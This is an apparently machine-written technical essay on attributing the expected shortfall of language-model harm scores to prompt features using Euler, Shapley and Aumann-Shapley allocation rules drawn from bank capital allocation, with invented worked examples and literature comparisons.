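# Allocating tail risk to input features: Euler and Shapley allocations of expected shortfall as explanations of rare harmful model outputs

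## What changes when tail risk is attributed instead of an average?

Feature attribution methods explain a statistical model by dividing a number computed from its output among its inputs, or features. For a model that predicts house prices, such a method might divide one predicted price into shares for the floor area and the street. Most of these methods divide a single prediction or an average over many predictions. An average gives little information about outputs that are rare and very bad. If a language model answers 990 prompts almost harmlessly and gives dangerous help on another ten, its average harm can be low, and attributing that average to features may mostly explain the 990 answers.

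Banks and insurers have long summarised their worst possible losses in one figure, a risk measure, and split that figure among business units or assets. This is called capital allocation, because the figure usually determines how much money the firm must hold in reserve. The same method can be applied to a model by scoring every output for harm, computing a risk measure of the scores, and dividing it among the features. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) shows how much such a division can differ from the usual kind. In a portfolio of two assets, one with a fluctuating return and one that pays a fixed rate, the fixed asset accounts for part of each day's return but none of the standard deviation, because its return never changes.

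### Example A

In an invented example, someone sends a model 1,000 prompts and gives each output a severity score, which is higher for more harmful outputs. Two features of the prompts affect the score. Feature 1, say a rude tone, is present in 500 prompts and adds 2. Feature 2, say an odd phrasing that gets past the model's refusals, is present in 10 prompts and adds 50. Five prompts have both features. So 495 outputs score 0, another 495 score 2, five score 50 and five score 52.

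The scores sum to 1,500 and their mean is 1.5. Feature 1, the rude tone, contributes 1 of that and feature 2 contributes 0.5, so measured by the mean, the tone is twice as large a problem. But the worst 1% of outputs come from exactly the ten prompts that have feature 2, and anyone who read those ten would worry about feature 2 before the tone.

### Measures of the tail

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) defines value-at-risk (VaR) at the 99% level as the 99% quantile, which here is the lowest severity score that at least 99% of the outputs do not exceed. In Example A, exactly 990 of the 1,000 outputs score 2 or less, so VaR is 2. Any cut between 2 and 50 would separate these outputs from the worst ten, and the convention takes the lowest. The weakness behind the odd result is not limited to this boundary case, however. VaR marks where the tail begins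 but does not measure how severe the outputs beyond that point are. If feature 2 had added 5,000 to the severity instead of 50, VaR would still be 2.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average severity over the worst share of outputs. For the worst 1% in Example A that means the average of ten scores, which is 51. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, present it as the answer to a better question. VaR tells a bank, roughly, the minimum loss in its worst cases, and they found it strange that this was the figure everyone asked for when the expected loss in those cases is the more natural thing to want. Written with $q_u$ for the quantile at level $u$, the definition is

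$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u \, du .$$

ES at the 1% level averages only as many outputs as make up the worst 1%. Averaging every output that scores at or above VaR gives the same answer when the scores spread out smoothly, but it can give a very different one when many outputs tie. In Example A, 505 outputs score 2 or more, and their average is 2.97, whereas ES is 51. ES also changes only gradually when the analyst changes the level, as Acerbi and Tasche prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002). Narrowing the tail in Example A from the worst 1% to the worst 0.9% moves ES from 51 to 51.1, while VaR rises from 2 to 50. ES is also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or tail value-at-risk (TVaR), although some writers use such names for the average of all outputs at or above VaR.

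The mean, VaR and ES all belong to one family, the distortion risk measures. Each is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the severity score, and only the weights differ. The mean weights every quantile equally. ES at 99% gives nothing to the quantiles below that level and a hundred times the ordinary weight to those above it. VaR puts everything on a single quantile. The name comes from another way of writing the same thing, which Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) set out in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*. For a severity score $X$ that is never negative,

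$$\rho_h(X) = \int_0^\infty h\big(P(X>t)\big)\, dt ,$$

where the distortion $h$ is a nondecreasing function, with $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$, that replaces each probability with a distorted one. If $h(p)=p$, the integral is the ordinary mean. For ES at 99% the distortion is $h(p)=\min(100p,1)$, so an event with a probability of 1% or more counts as certain, and one with a probability of 0.5% counts as an even chance. In Example A the score exceeds every level below 50 with a probability of at least 1%, which contributes 50 to the integral. It exceeds the levels between 50 and 52 with a probability of 0.5%, which contributes half of 2. The total is 51 again.

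### Coherence, and why VaR fails it

The usual test for a risk measure is coherence, which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues defined by four conditions in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). If one set of outputs is at least as severe as another in every case, its risk must be at least as high (monotonicity). Adding a constant to every score must add the same constant to the risk (translation invariance). Multiplying every score by a positive constant must multiply the risk by the same constant (homogeneity of degree one). The risk of two scores added together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity), which is the only one of the four conditions that VaR breaks.

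Acerbi and Tasche's example of two risky bonds is easy to adapt to prompts. Suppose two features each occur in 6 of 1,000 prompts, never together, and each adds 50 to the severity. With either feature alone, 994 outputs score 0, so VaR at 99% is 0. With both, 12 outputs score 50, which is more than 1%, so VaR is 50. Any division of that 50 between the features must assign at least one of them more than its VaR alone. ES avoids this problem on the same numbers. Each feature's ten worst outputs are six 50s and four zeros, which average 30. The combined ES is 50, less than the sum of 60, so it can be divided without assigning either feature more than its ES alone.

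ES always passes this test, which is easy to see for a finite sample. Neither component can average more over the sum's ten worst outputs than over its own ten worst. In attribution, when severity is a sum of parts and the risk measure is subadditive, no part's share exceeds its stand-alone risk. Chen proves this for one allocation rule, and Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, proves it for another, given a smooth and homogeneous measure.

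*New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) credits Hardy and Wirch with the result that a distortion risk measure is coherent if and only if its distortion $h$ is concave. This means that the weights on the quantiles must never fall as the outputs get worse. ES and the mean meet this criterion, but VaR does not, because it gives all its weight to one quantile and none to the worse ones.

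How much this should count against VaR depends on taste and purpose. Acerbi and Tasche do not call an incoherent measure a risk measure, and they compare using VaR to measuring temperature with a barometer. Emmer and colleagues count both VaR and variance as risk measures, and this broader usage is more convenient for comparing attributions. Subadditivity is itself open to dispute. Merging two banks can create a route for contagion that neither had before. Subadditivity also guarantees nothing about features that do harm only in combination, because their joint effect is not a sum of separate effects.

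### The Shapley value and SHAP

A risk measure yields a total. Dividing the total takes a second rule, and the one that dominates feature attribution comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among players; here the players are features. Assign to every set $S$ of features a coalition value $v(S)$, the total that results when only the features in $S$ are present. With $M$ for the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

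$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|M|-|S|-1)!}{|M|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

The factorials only count orderings. Feature $i$'s Shapley allocation is the change in the total when that feature joins, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the whole, $v(M)-v(\varnothing)$ (called efficiency in game theory and full allocation in finance). Two features that make the same difference to every coalition must receive the same share (symmetry), and a feature that makes no difference to any coalition must receive nothing (the dummy or null-player axiom). If the coalition values are the sum of two sets of coalition values, the shares must be the sums of the corresponding shares (linearity). Shapley needed only three axioms because his version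 of efficiency already implies the null-player axiom (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms still determine the shares when applied only to the game at hand and to games built from its subgames.

All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the coalition values. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to replace it, such as a fixed value, an average or a random draw. The choice of replacement is called the absence rule, and the axioms do not specify one. This causes no problem for the mean in Example A. If an absent feature adds nothing, the coalition values are 0 with no features, 1 with feature 1 alone, 0.5 with feature 2 alone and 1.5 with both. Each feature makes the same difference whichever comes first, so the Shapley shares are 1 and 0.5, as before.

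SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, applies the Shapley formula to one output at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the value of a coalition $S$ as the expected output given only the features in $S$. The shares therefore add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ simplifies to $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Example A is linear, and its features are independent because feature 2 occurs in 1% of the prompts with a rude tone and in 1% of the rest.

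| Features in the prompt | Prompts | Severity | SHAP value, feature 1 | SHAP value, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 495 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| feature 1 only | 495 | 2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| feature 2 only | 5 | 50 | −1 | +49.5 |
| both | 5 | 52 | +1 | +49.5 |

Each row is a local explanation, meaning it explains a single output. The mean of 1.5 plus the two SHAP values equals that output's severity. The local explanations are just what one would hope for in the ten worst outputs, where feature 2 always has a SHAP value of 49.5.

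The information is lost when local explanations are combined into a global ranking. To rank features over a whole data set, analysts commonly average the absolute SHAP values, because the signed values would cancel to zero. Feature 1 averages 1.00. Feature 2 scores 49.5 in the 1% of prompts that contain it and 0.5 in the other 99%, which averages to 0.99, so the two features rank almost equally. Half of feature 2's average comes from the 990 prompts that do not contain it.

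Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), who invented the method, warn in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a bar chart of average magnitudes doesn't separate how common an effect is from how large it is. They instead plot one dot per case. In their model of mortality, fitted to 14,407 people from an American health survey, the dots for many medical tests had long tails to the right, because these measurements barely mattered for most people but mattered a great deal for a few. A similar plot of Example A would show ten dots far from the rest, which is enough when there are only two features. With hundreds of features, the reader would have to compare the tails by eye, whereas an attribution of ES gives each feature a share of the total ES.

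### The variance sees it too

The variance of the severity score also identifies feature 2. Chen notes that for a sum of parts, each part's Shapley share of the variance is its own variance plus its covariances with the others. The covariance in Example A is zero, so feature 1 contributes $2^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ and feature 2 contributes $50^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 24.75$, or 96% of the total. An alarm for rare, large effects therefore does not require a quantile, and comparing tail measures only with the mean makes a weaker case for them than it seems to.

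Variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, which Emmer and colleagues count among its main drawbacks. If every output in Example A instead started at a severity of 50 and feature 2 subtracted 50, the variance shares would still be 1 and 24.75, but feature 2 would now mark the ten least harmful of the thousand outputs.

Variance attribution can also rank a feature that produces ordinary spread above the one that produces the tail. If feature 1 in the original example adds 12 instead of 2, its variance share rises to 36 and exceeds feature 2's, although the ten worst outputs are still the ten with feature 2. A feature present in every prompt, such as a fixed instruction that adds 3 to each score, contributes no variance, but it adds the full 3 to ES because ES is translation invariant. Whether that 3 belongs in an account of rare harms is debatable, since it is part of the scores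 in the tail but doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

### Two questions

Choosing a risk measure fixes the total but not how to divide it. In Example A, the standard deviation is 5.07. Its Shapley allocation, with absent features again adding nothing, gives feature 1 a share of 0.55, while the Euler allocation, a standard rule in finance, gives it 0.20. Under the Euler rule, each part's share is its size times the rate at which the risk measure changes as that part is scaled. Both sets of shares add up to 5.07, and each rule is supported by a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only allocation that satisfies its axioms. For smooth risk measures, Tasche proves that only the Euler shares are a reliable guide to which parts to expand. With these shares, if a part earns more per unit of its allocated risk than the whole portfolio does, adding a little more of it improves the portfolio's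 ratio of return to risk. These results leave open whether ES has one correct allocation or a different one for each set of demands.

Even agreed shares may not explain the harm. In Example A, feature 2 raises the severity by construction. In real data, a feature may be common in the worst 1% only because it tends to occur alongside whatever causes the harm, and an ES allocation would still give it a share.

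## How do the Euler, Shapley and Aumann-Shapley rules divide expected shortfall?

The three rules are easiest to follow when the severity score is a sum, $X = X_1 + \dots + X_n$, where $X_i$ is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the score. In Example A, $X_1$ is 2 where the tone is rude, $X_2$ is 50 where the phrasing is odd, and each is 0 otherwise. A bank's loss is likewise the sum of its business units' losses, and most of the theory of capital allocation assumes this structure. Features that interact require further choices, which are hard to judge without first understanding the simple case.

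### The Euler allocation

Tasche attaches a weight $u_i$ to each part and treats the risk of the weighted sum as a function of the weights:

$$f(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \rho(u_1X_1+\dots+u_nX_n).$$

In a bank, a weight is an amount of money invested. Here, a weight of 1.1 on the rude tone would make it add 2.2 to the severity instead of 2. The real scores correspond to every weight being equal to 1. The Euler share of part $i$ is $\partial f/\partial u_i$ at $(1,\dots,1)$, which is the slope of $f$ there when only $u_i$ changes.

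Slopes do not add up to the total in general. They do if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one, because then multiplying all the weights by $t$ multiplies the risk by $t$, so that $f(tu) = t f(u)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t=1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i u_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(u) = f(u).$$

When all weights equal 1, the left side of the theorem's equation is the sum of the Euler shares and the right side is $\rho(X)$. Conversely, if $f$ is continuously differentiable and the equation holds for every set of weights, then $f$ is homogeneous of degree one.

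Sui and Tang (2026), in *RiskTrace*, describe the same result geometrically. The graph of a homogeneous function is a cone with its tip at the origin, so any plane tangent to it passes through the origin and has no intercept. A fixed offset creates an intercept. If every output in Example A started from a baseline severity of 3 that belonged to no feature, ES would be 54, but the slopes would still sum to 51, and someone would have to decide what to do with the other 3. Sui and Tang found that the Euler shares fail to add up in seven of the eleven frameworks they examined for bank capital, margin and insurance solvency. The reasons include fixed offsets, caps, and surcharges that grow faster than the position, none of which arise in the ES of a plain sum.

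### From slopes to averages

The derivative has a closed form for the usual risk measures. Tasche gives the formulas for profits and losses, and the versions below are for severity scores.

| Risk measure | Euler share of part $i$ | Total in Example A | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $\mathrm{cov}(X_i,X)/\sigma(X)$ | 5.074 | 0.197 | 4.877 |
| VaR at 99% | mean of $X_i$ over outputs that score exactly VaR | 2 | 2 | 0 |
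| ES at 99% | mean of $X_i$ over the tail | 51 | 1 | 50 |

The first formula follows from the variance, whose slope in $u_i$ is $2\,\mathrm{cov}(X_i,X)$. By the chain rule, the slope of the standard deviation is this divided by twice the standard deviation, which equals the covariance divided by the standard deviation.

For VaR, suppose the weight on part $i$ rises by a small amount $h$. Each output's score then rises by $h$ times its $X_i$. The quantile moves with the outputs whose scores equal it, so it rises by $h$ times their average $X_i$.

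For ES, the same small increase raises the average of the worst ten outputs by $h$ times the average $X_i$ among those ten. It may also push an eleventh output into the tail in place of the tenth, but only if their scores were almost equal to begin with, and then the swap hardly changes the average. When the scores spread out smoothly, the Euler share of ES is therefore

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X_i \mid X) = E\big[X_i \mid X \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big].$$

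This is the easiest of the three to read. Collect the worst outputs and average each feature's part over them. In Example A the rude tone is present in five of the ten worst prompts and adds 2 in each, which averages to 1. The odd phrasing is present in all ten and adds 50 each time. Anyone can check the result by reading ten prompts. (Because so many outputs tie at VaR here, the average has to run over the worst ten only.)

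A share of the standard deviation, by contrast, depends on all 1,000 outputs, most of them nearly harmless. The VaR shares depend only on the 495 outputs that score exactly 2. None of those outputs has the odd phrasing, so the rude tone receives all of the VaR.

*Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) gives an example with two independent losses, one of 200 and one of 100, each occurring with a probability of 0.75%. The VaR of their sum at 99% is 100, and the total can equal 100 only if the smaller loss occurs alone. Dividing VaR therefore assigns the whole 100 to the smaller loss and nothing to the larger one. Dividing ES instead assigns about 150 to the larger loss and about 26 to the smaller one.

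VaR shares are also harder to estimate. Tasche shows that for the standard deviation and ES, an analyst can apply the formula directly to the sample. For VaR this fails when the scores are continuous, because only one sampled output sits at the quantile. The usual remedies are to average over neighbouring outputs or to predict each part from the total by regression. Regression can be badly wrong, as in Example A, where its simplest, linear form gives the two features shares of 1.02 and 0.98 instead of the exact 2 and 0.

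ES is a special case of a formula that Tsanakas and Barnett (2003), in *Risk capital allocation and cooperative pricing of insurance liabilities*, derived for smooth distortion risk measures. With $h$ for the distortion and $\bar F(x)$ for the probability that the severity exceeds $x$, the share of part $i$ is

$$E\big[X_i\, h'(\bar F(X))\big].$$

Each output's weight depends on its rank, not its severity. For ES at 99%, the weight is 100 in the tail and 0 elsewhere, so the weighted average is again the average over the tail.

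### Ties

The derivation assumed that $f$ has a slope, and ES sometimes has none. Suppose two features each add 50 to the output in ten prompts, and never occur together. Twenty outputs then tie at 50, and any ten of them could count as the worst ten. If the weight on the first feature rises slightly, its ten prompts fill the tail and ES rises at a rate of 50. If the weight falls slightly, the other ten prompts fill the tail and ES doesn't change, so ES has no single slope at the original weight.

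Sui and Tang work through a two-trade version of this case. Every division from "all to the first" to "all to the second" adds up to the total and is consistent with the slopes on either side. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but it isn't a measured sensitivity. Removal effects don't help choose a division, because removing either feature leaves ES at 50 and both effects are therefore zero. Exact ties are unusual among continuous losses but likely among severity scores if a grader gives whole numbers from 1 to 10.

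Not every tie makes the tail ambiguous. In Example A, five outputs tie at 52 and five at 50, but the eleventh-worst output scores only 2, so the tail clearly consists of the ten tied outputs.

### The Shapley allocation

The Shapley rule needs a coalition value for every set of features. For a sum of parts the natural choice, which Tsanakas and Barnett also use for pooled insurance liabilities, is the ES of the parts present:

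$$v(S) = \mathrm{ES}_\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\in S} X_i\Big).$$

An absent part adds nothing, so the value with no parts is 0. The worst ten outputs are picked separately for each coalition. With the rude tone alone, 500 outputs score 2, so the worst ten all score 2 and the coalition's value is 2. The odd phrasing alone has a value of 50, and the two together have a value of 51. The two parts can be added in only two orders.

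| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 2 | 49 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 | 50 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 1.5 | 49.5 |

Both rules divide the same 51, but the rude tone's share is half as large again under Shapley as under Euler.

### The Aumann-Shapley allocation

Shapley adds each feature all at once. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the idea to players who can take part to any degree. The Aumann-Shapley allocation starts with every weight at zero, raises all the weights together to 1, and adds up each part's slope along the way:

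$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The path is the straight line from the origin to the point where all the weights are 1. For a homogeneous risk measure, each partial derivative is constant along this line, because differentiating $f(tu)=tf(u)$ with respect to $u_i$ gives $t\,\partial_i f(tu) = t\,\partial_i f(u)$, and the factor $t$ cancels. Integrating a constant from 0 to 1 returns the constant, so the Aumann-Shapley share equals the Euler share.

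In Example A, when both features are at a tenth of their strength, the scores are 0, 0.2, 5 and 5.2. The same ten prompts are still the worst, and half of them have a rude tone. The slopes are 1 and 50 at every point on the ray, so the shares are also 1 and 50. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, derived the Aumann-Shapley value from a list of properties that an allocation should have, and recommended it as both coherent and practical. For ES, it takes no more work than the Euler allocation.

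The three rules can give different allocations when homogeneity fails. Sui and Tang use a capital charge on two trades that equals the larger of $2+u_1+u_2$ and $1+3u_1+2u_2$. The charge is 6 at full size ($u_1=u_2=1$) and 2 for an empty portfolio. The Euler shares are the slopes at full size, 3 and 2. The Aumann-Shapley shares average the slopes as both trades grow together from zero to full size. The first expression is larger for the first third of the way and the second after that, so the shares are $\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times3=\tfrac73$ and $\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times2=\tfrac53$. The Shapley shares are $\tfrac52$ and $\tfrac32$. The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley shares each sum to 4, the difference between the full and empty charges. The Euler shares sum to 5, which is neither that difference nor the full charge.

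### Why Shapley gives a different answer for ES

With two parts, a part's Shapley share is the average of its stand-alone risk and its removal effect. The rude tone has a stand-alone risk of 2 and a removal effect of 1, and the odd phrasing has 50 and 49. Tasche proves that when the risk measure is smooth, subadditive and homogeneous of degree one, the Euler share also lies between the removal effect and the stand-alone risk. The Shapley share is always the midpoint, but the Euler share depends on which features occur together in the tail. In Example A, the Euler share equals the removal effect for the rude tone, which is 1, and the stand-alone risk for the odd phrasing, which is 50.

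With more parts, the stand-alone risk and the removal effect each have a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley share, as Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025) note in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*. No other coalition has a larger weight. A part's stand-alone risk therefore always counts toward its share, even if the part never occurs by itself in the data.

The effect is clearer if we change Example A so that the rude tone still occurs in 500 prompts, but in none of the ten with the odd phrasing. The ten worst outputs then all score 50 and none has the rude tone, so the tone's Euler share is 0. Its Shapley share is 1, the average of its stand-alone ES of 2 and its removal effect of 0, so the Shapley rule attributes part of the worst outputs' severity to a feature that is absent from all of them.

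This is hard to defend as a description of those ten outputs, but it makes more sense as an answer to a question about repairs. If the developer fixed the odd phrasing, the worst outputs would be the ones with a rude tone, and ES would be 2 rather than 0. The Shapley share includes that possibility and the Euler share doesn't, because it only describes small changes to the current model.

Tasche calls the ratio of a feature's Euler share to its stand-alone risk the marginal diversification index and uses it to find concentrations of risk. In the original Example A, the index is 50/50 = 1 for the odd phrasing and 1/2 for the rude tone. The odd phrasing therefore contributes all of its stand-alone risk to the total, while the rude tone contributes only half.

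*Properties of risk capital allocation methods* (Balog, Bátyi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three business units and four equally likely scenarios. ES covers the worst quarter of outcomes, so it equals the largest loss.

| Scenario | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 107 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 99 | 105 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 99 | 105 |

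The Euler shares are the losses in the second scenario: 3, 4 and 100. The Shapley shares are 6.5, 6.5 and 94. Units 1 and 2 make the same difference to every coalition they can join, so the symmetry axiom requires equal shares. Both units also have a stand-alone ES of 10, from a scenario in which the bank as a whole loses only 20. That scenario has a considerable effect on the Shapley shares but none on the Euler shares. But the Euler shares depend only on the worst scenario, so if scenario 3 were slightly worse, with a total loss above 107, unit 1's share would jump from 3 to about 6 and unit 2's would fall from 4 to 0.

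### Agreement for the variance

The difference between the rules disappears if the total is the variance. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, prove this for any distribution with a finite variance. When part $i$ joins a coalition, the variance rises by part $i$'s own variance plus twice its covariance with each part already there. Over all orders, any other part comes before part $i$ exactly half the time. The 2 and the half cancel, which leaves the formula that Chen gives:

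$$\mathrm{var}(X_i) + \sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{cov}(X_i,X_j) = \mathrm{cov}(X_i,X).$$

Doubling every part quadruples the variance, so the variance is homogeneous of degree two and the plain Euler slopes sum to twice the total. Halving them gives $\mathrm{cov}(X_i,X)$ again. The ray integral needs no separate halving, because the slope at a fraction $t$ of the way is $2t\,\mathrm{cov}(X_i,X)$, which integrates to the covariance. All three rules therefore agree once the Euler slopes are halved.

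The three rules agree on variance because the variance of a sum contains only terms for single parts and pairs of parts, and each rule splits every pair's term equally. The agreement fails for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. In Example A, the rude tone has a standard deviation of 1 on its own but adds only 0.10 when the odd phrasing is already there, which is why its Shapley share is 0.55 and its Euler share is 0.20. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found no similarly simple formula for the Shapley shares of the standard deviation.

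### Negative shares and cancelling parts

A part that lowers the severity of the worst outputs has a negative average over the tail, so its Euler share is negative. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that ES shares can be negative when parts of a portfolio hedge one another, meaning that one gains when another loses. Shares of the variance can also be negative. In an example by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, the second part is always minus twice the first, and their shares are −1 and 2.

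A part that is risky on its own can still have a negative share. Holden describes a portfolio with three units of one asset and one unit of a second. A unit of the second asset can lose twice as much as a unit of the first, but it loses only when the first gains. The portfolio does worst when the first asset falls, and the second then rises and reduces the loss. Holden argues that the second asset's negative VaR share should not be corrected, because that would hide the diversification.

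Shapley shares can also be negative, but the stand-alone term pulls them upwards. Scaringi and Bianchetti compared the rules on five normally distributed units with equal variances. Four had pairwise correlations of +30%, and the fifth had a correlation of −30% with each of them. The total VaR was 5.78, so a split that ignored correlations would give each unit 1.16. The fifth unit's Shapley share was about 0.31, which is 73% less. Its Euler share was slightly negative. The exact Euler share for normal variables is proportional to the covariance with the total, which gives about −0.19.

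Banks dislike negative capital allocations, and Scaringi and Bianchetti offer two ways to remove them. The first sets negative shares to zero and rescales the others. The second replaces each share with its absolute value and then rescales. Both would lose useful information in an explanation of a model, and the second would list a feature that makes the worst outputs milder as a contributor to their severity.

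The rules also differ in how they treat groups of features whose effects cancel. Suppose feature *a* raises the severity by 10 in ten prompts and lowers it by 10 in ten others. Feature *b* does the opposite in the same twenty prompts, and feature *c* does the same as *a*. The total then equals *a* alone, with an ES of 10. The Euler shares of *a*, *b* and *c* are 10, −10 and 10, and the Shapley shares are 6.67, −3.33 and 6.67. Together, *a* and *b* never change a score, and their Euler shares sum to 0, but their Shapley shares sum to 3.33.

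If the analyst merges *a* and *b* into one feature, its Shapley share is 0 and the share of *c* rises from 6.67 to 10, although the outputs haven't changed. Merging leaves the Euler share of *c* unchanged and gives the merged feature the sum of the Euler shares of *a* and *b*, because the average of a sum over the tail is the sum of the averages. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that Shapley shares of the standard deviation also depend on how parts are grouped, using three independent parts with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. The first part's Shapley share is 0.45 if the other two count separately and 0.57 if they count as one.

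A bank's trading desks belong to larger divisions, and the Shapley shares of the desks need not sum to the share of their division. Scaringi and Bianchetti propose several corrections, the simplest of which rescales the desks' shares so that they sum to the division's share. Anyone who attributes severity to prompts has to decide whether a five-word phrase is one feature or five, and under Shapley that decision also affects the shares of all the other features.

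### Comparisons in finance

Researchers in finance have compared the rules on larger problems and disagree about which to recommend. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) argues for Shapley as a fair way to attribute a portfolio's risk to the factors behind it. Balog, in *Risk based capital allocation*, compared six methods and recommended the Euler allocation of ES. The Euler allocation met every criterion except symmetry, which Balog does not consider desirable.

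Balog and colleagues later compared seven methods, in the 2014 working paper that preceded their journal article *Properties and comparison of risk capital allocation methods* (2017). Their simulations tested whether an allocation is in the core, which means that no group of units receives more than the group's own ES. They drew 100,000 random correlation matrices, simulated 1,000 returns for each, and computed ES over the worst 1%. With normally distributed returns, the allocations were in the core this often:

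| Method | Three units | Four units |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley | 59% | 40% |
| Proportional to stand-alone ES | 26% | 10% |
| Proportional to removal effects | 20% | 7% |

The Shapley figures hardly changed when returns had much heavier tails, at 57% and 39%. Euler's perfect score was expected because no group can average a larger loss over the total's worst outcomes than over its own worst outcomes. The exception is when outcomes tie at the edge of the tail. Balog and colleagues use the upward slope in that case, which in one of their examples gives two units shares of 9 and 7 out of a total of 9. Random continuous returns almost never produce such ties.

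The core matters to a bank because a division that has to hold more capital inside the bank than it would need outside has a reason to complain or leave. That reason doesn't apply to features, which can't leave a prompt, but violating the core can still mislead a reader of the attribution. The cancelling features *a* and *b*, for example, have a combined share of 3.33 although their combined ES is 0. According to Balog and colleagues, Shapley's advantages include symmetry and the guarantee that a part's share never rises when its contribution to every coalition falls. The Euler rule guarantees neither, and no rule can provide both while satisfying the core for every coherent risk measure.

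Scaringi and Bianchetti, of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, judged Shapley the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties and computing effort. They first tested the rules on ten independent, identical normal variables, where each unit should receive a tenth of the total. With up to a million samples, the Shapley shares converged to the right values for the standard deviation, VaR and ES. The Euler shares converged for the standard deviation and ES, but the direct Euler calculation did not converge for VaR. Regression and smoothing gave usable approximations in that case.

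Scaringi and Bianchetti then applied the allocation methods to a realistic trading portfolio of hundreds of thousands of instruments. They used the risk measure of the Basel 2.5 banking rules, which adds ordinary VaR to a VaR computed for a period of market stress. The portfolio had four trading desks at its top level. One desk had the largest stand-alone risk, so a proportional split gave it the largest share, but removing it would have changed the total very little because it offset the others. Shapley gave it less than the proportional split did. The two approximate Euler methods differed significantly from the other allocations, and Scaringi and Bianchetti judged that neither came close to the theoretical Euler shares.

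This is good evidence against Euler shares of VaR, but only weak evidence about ES. The second realistic test used a standard formula based on sensitivities, from the newer Basel rules (the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book), so it didn't test ES either. The Euler rule worked in the one test that applied it to ES.

Euler shares also take less computation. For ES they need a single pass over the tail, whereas exact Shapley shares need the risk of every coalition, and each extra part doubles the number of coalitions. For exact Shapley shares of VaR on a laptop with 1,000 samples, Scaringi and Bianchetti give times of 1.4 seconds for 10 units, 47 minutes for 20 and almost six days for 27. Beyond 10 to 14 units they recommend averaging over randomly chosen orders. Computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of units, and the estimated shares still add up exactly to the total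 because the increments in every order do. With 20 units, 5,000 pairs of orders, each order paired with its reverse, gave good estimates. These timings also depend on severity being a sum, which lets the computer find a coalition's scores by adding up stored parts, without running the underlying model again.

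## When the parts add up, does the risk measure determine the allocation?

A risk measure determines the allocation only if it has a well-defined slope at the scores in question and is combined with a list of requirements that the shares must meet. Under these conditions, three theorems from finance each single out the Euler allocation. A different list that sounds just as reasonable leads to the Shapley allocation. Here the severity score is still a sum of parts, and $f(u)$ is the risk of that sum when part $i$ has weight $u_i$.

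### Which part to enlarge

Tasche proved his theorem in 1999 for an investor who wants a higher ratio of return to risk. Part $i$ has an expected return of $m_i$ per unit, so the whole portfolio returns $R(u)=\sum_i u_i m_i$. An allocation assigns a risk of $k_i$ to each unit of part $i$. The investor enlarges a part if its ratio, $m_i/k_i$, is higher than the portfolio's ratio, $R/f$, and shrinks it if it is lower. As Kromer and Overbeck (2013) explain in *Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement*, Tasche requires this rule to be right for small changes to any part, whatever the weights and returns. If $f$ has continuous partial derivatives and each $k_i$ varies continuously with the weights, only the Euler allocation, $k_i=\partial f/\partial u_i$, meets this requirement.

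The proof rests on the quotient rule. When $u_i$ grows, the ratio $R/f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{m_i f - R\,\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}}{f^2}.$$

With positive risk and return, the ratio therefore rises exactly when $m_i f/R$ is greater than the slope $\partial f/\partial u_i$. If an investor uses a share that differs from the slope, some set of returns will put $m_i f/R$ between the two, and advice based on that share will then be wrong.

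Treat Example A as a portfolio in which the rude tone earns 1.25 and the odd phrasing earns 49.75. The total return is 51, the same as ES, so the ratio of return to ES is 1. The rude tone's own ratio is 1.25 with its Euler share of 1, which implies that enlarging it would improve the portfolio's ratio, but 0.83 with its Shapley share of 1.5, which implies that shrinking it would. Enlarging it by 10% raises the return to 51.125 and ES to only 51.1, so the portfolio's ratio improves and the Euler share is correct.

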